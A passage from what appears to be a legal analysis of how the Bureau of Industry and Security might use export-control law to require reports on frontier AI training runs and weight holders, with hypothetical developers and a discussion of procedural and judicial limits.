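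Some of the officials' aims had little to do with exports. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the proposal, it said the information was vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". A developer could cite that statement to challenge a later rule under ECRA, arguing that BIS was using export law for a purpose it had earlier pursued under a different act. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, so BIS could not revive the proposal on the same basis.

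### Reports as the price of a licence

BIS has an easier way to get much of the same information. Section 4813(a)(5) lets it attach conditions to licences, and paragraph (14) lets it create exceptions for exporters who meet its terms. It could therefore restore the licence requirement for closed weights and exempt any company that agreed to report.

Conditions of this kind can cover domestic facts. Under the January 2026 rule on chips for China, an applicant must tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how many of the same chips it has shipped to customers in the United States, and certify that total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half that number. ECRA gives BIS no general power to collect domestic sales figures, but BIS needs them here to judge whether an export would leave American buyers short. A company that wants to keep its figures private can choose not to sell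 those chips to China.

Suppose BIS relists weights above 10^26 operations and requires a licence for every foreign recipient, including staff. Calder, an imaginary laboratory in Seattle, has 40 foreign engineers who work directly with its weights. It also keeps a copy in Dublin to serve European customers. BIS offers an exception to developers that report three things:

- the number of operations used to train each exported model;
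- any run above the threshold planned for the next six months;
- everyone who holds a copy of the weights, including Americans.

The figure for operations is easy to justify because it determines whether the entry covers the model. The list of holders is also defensible, because a company that has lost track of its copies cannot credibly promise that they will stay with approved recipients. The report on future runs is harder to connect to an existing export, but Calder's foreign engineers will receive checkpoints of the next model during training, so Calder will need the exception again as soon as the run passes the threshold.

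Calder would probably file the reports, because its alternatives have drawbacks. It could refuse the terms and apply for licences instead, but it would need one for Dublin and authorisation for 40 engineers. Congress's target of 30 days per decision isn't binding, and BIS could ask for the same information in the applications. Calder could also bring the European copy home and keep foreign staff away from the weights, but it might lose some of the people it needs to train the next model.

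The Texas company has no foreign staff and no foreign customers, so it has no use for the exception. It could train a model with 10^27 operations and share it with ten American companies without telling BIS. It would have a use for the exception only if it hired a foreign engineer to work on the weights or wanted to send a copy abroad.

| Information | Imaginary rule, applied directly | Exception, for Calder | Exception, for the Texas company |
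| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large training runs | Probably beyond the act | Reported | Not reported |
| Foreign recipients of weights | Probably valid | Reported | None to report |
| American recipients in the United States | Almost certainly beyond the act | Reported | Not reported |

A developer with foreign customers but no foreign staff falls between the two. It needs the exception if it sends those customers the weights or stores the weights in their countries. If it serves the customers online from Oregon, it needs the exception only if remote access counts as an export. The legal basis for that position is weak, but the June 2026 shutdown showed how quickly a developer may give way when Commerce takes it.

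Under the November 2026 rule, an American company can receive advanced chips in Malaysia or Brazil without the new country licence if the exporter, reexporter or transferor files reports, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS could also add questions to these reports about what the buyer intends to train. It would not have to relist weights to do so, and the questions could cover a developer that never shares its model with foreigners but wants a cheaper data centre in Johor.

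Paragraph (14) limits what BIS could ask for in this way, because it allows exceptions only "to further the objectives" of the act. A condition about a developer's marketing budget would fail that test, and a condition about safety testing for models the developer never exports might fail it too. BIS would also have to justify the licence requirement itself. If BIS controlled weights everywhere only to create an exception that everyone would need, a court might see the exception as the imaginary training report in another form.

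### Rulemaking without notice and review without the usual act

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and be ready to defend the result in court. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from that act's main provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. BIS could therefore issue the imaginary rule in final form and make it effective the same day.

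The Bureau of Industry and Security often consults the public anyway, sometimes after issuing a rule, as it did with its November 2026 rule. Section 4821(c) does require it to give the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees advance notice of any planned change to the EAR, with an explanation. The committees can object but cannot block the change on their own.

The Paperwork Reduction Act is one of two other procedural laws that still apply. Under it, nobody can be penalised for ignoring a federal request for information that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS accepts that its export rules must comply with the Act. For the 2024 proposal, it planned to use an existing approval for surveys of the defence industry, but that approval is based on the Defense Production Act, so a rule under ECRA would probably need a different approval. The budget office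 could delay the rule or demand changes.

The other is the Congressional Review Act, which GAO applied to BIS in its May 2026 decision on the diffusion rule. BIS would have to send the imaginary rule to Congress, which could pass a resolution rejecting it, but the President could veto the resolution.

Going to court would be harder. Without the Administrative Procedure Act, a developer could not bring the usual claim that BIS had acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence. It could still argue that BIS had exceeded its statutory authority, but the Supreme Court kept that kind of claim very narrow in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), requiring that the agency have acted entirely outside its powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in the statute. ECRA does not specifically prohibit reports on domestic training, so a court might leave the training report in place even if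 it doubted BIS's reading of the act. The developer's best reply would be section 4811(11), which allows BIS to use its powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the policy section, though this is not a very specific prohibition.

A developer could also argue that the exemption does not apply to the rule. Section 4821 covers functions exercised "under this subchapter", and a rule that ECRA does not authorise is arguably not such a function. If a court agreed, the rule would be subject to ordinary review. The government would answer that every plaintiff says the agency lacked authority, so this reading would leave the exemption with little effect.

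It is unclear how much weight a court would give BIS's interpretation. Cremean argues that courts will uphold export-related agency decisions. But in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. It based that ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act's review provisions, which section 4821 makes inapplicable to ECRA. Judges might still take the same approach to ECRA, since interpreting statutes is their ordinary work.

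Constitutional claims remain available, because courts require very clear language before concluding that Congress has barred all review of them. A developer might argue that the reports are compelled speech or that an inspection was an unreasonable search. Neither claim looks strong against a short, confidential report of commercial facts.

The Texas company might do better to refuse to file and wait. If BIS sent a subpoena for the missing details, a district judge would have to decide whether to enforce it, and the company could argue that the demand had nothing to do with enforcing export controls. If BIS sought a fine instead, section 4821 preserves the company's right to a hearing. In a criminal case, the company could argue that the rule was invalid and that it had no lawful duty to report. All of these routes are risky because civil fines apply to each violation, so a company that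 lost might owe one for every report it had failed to file.
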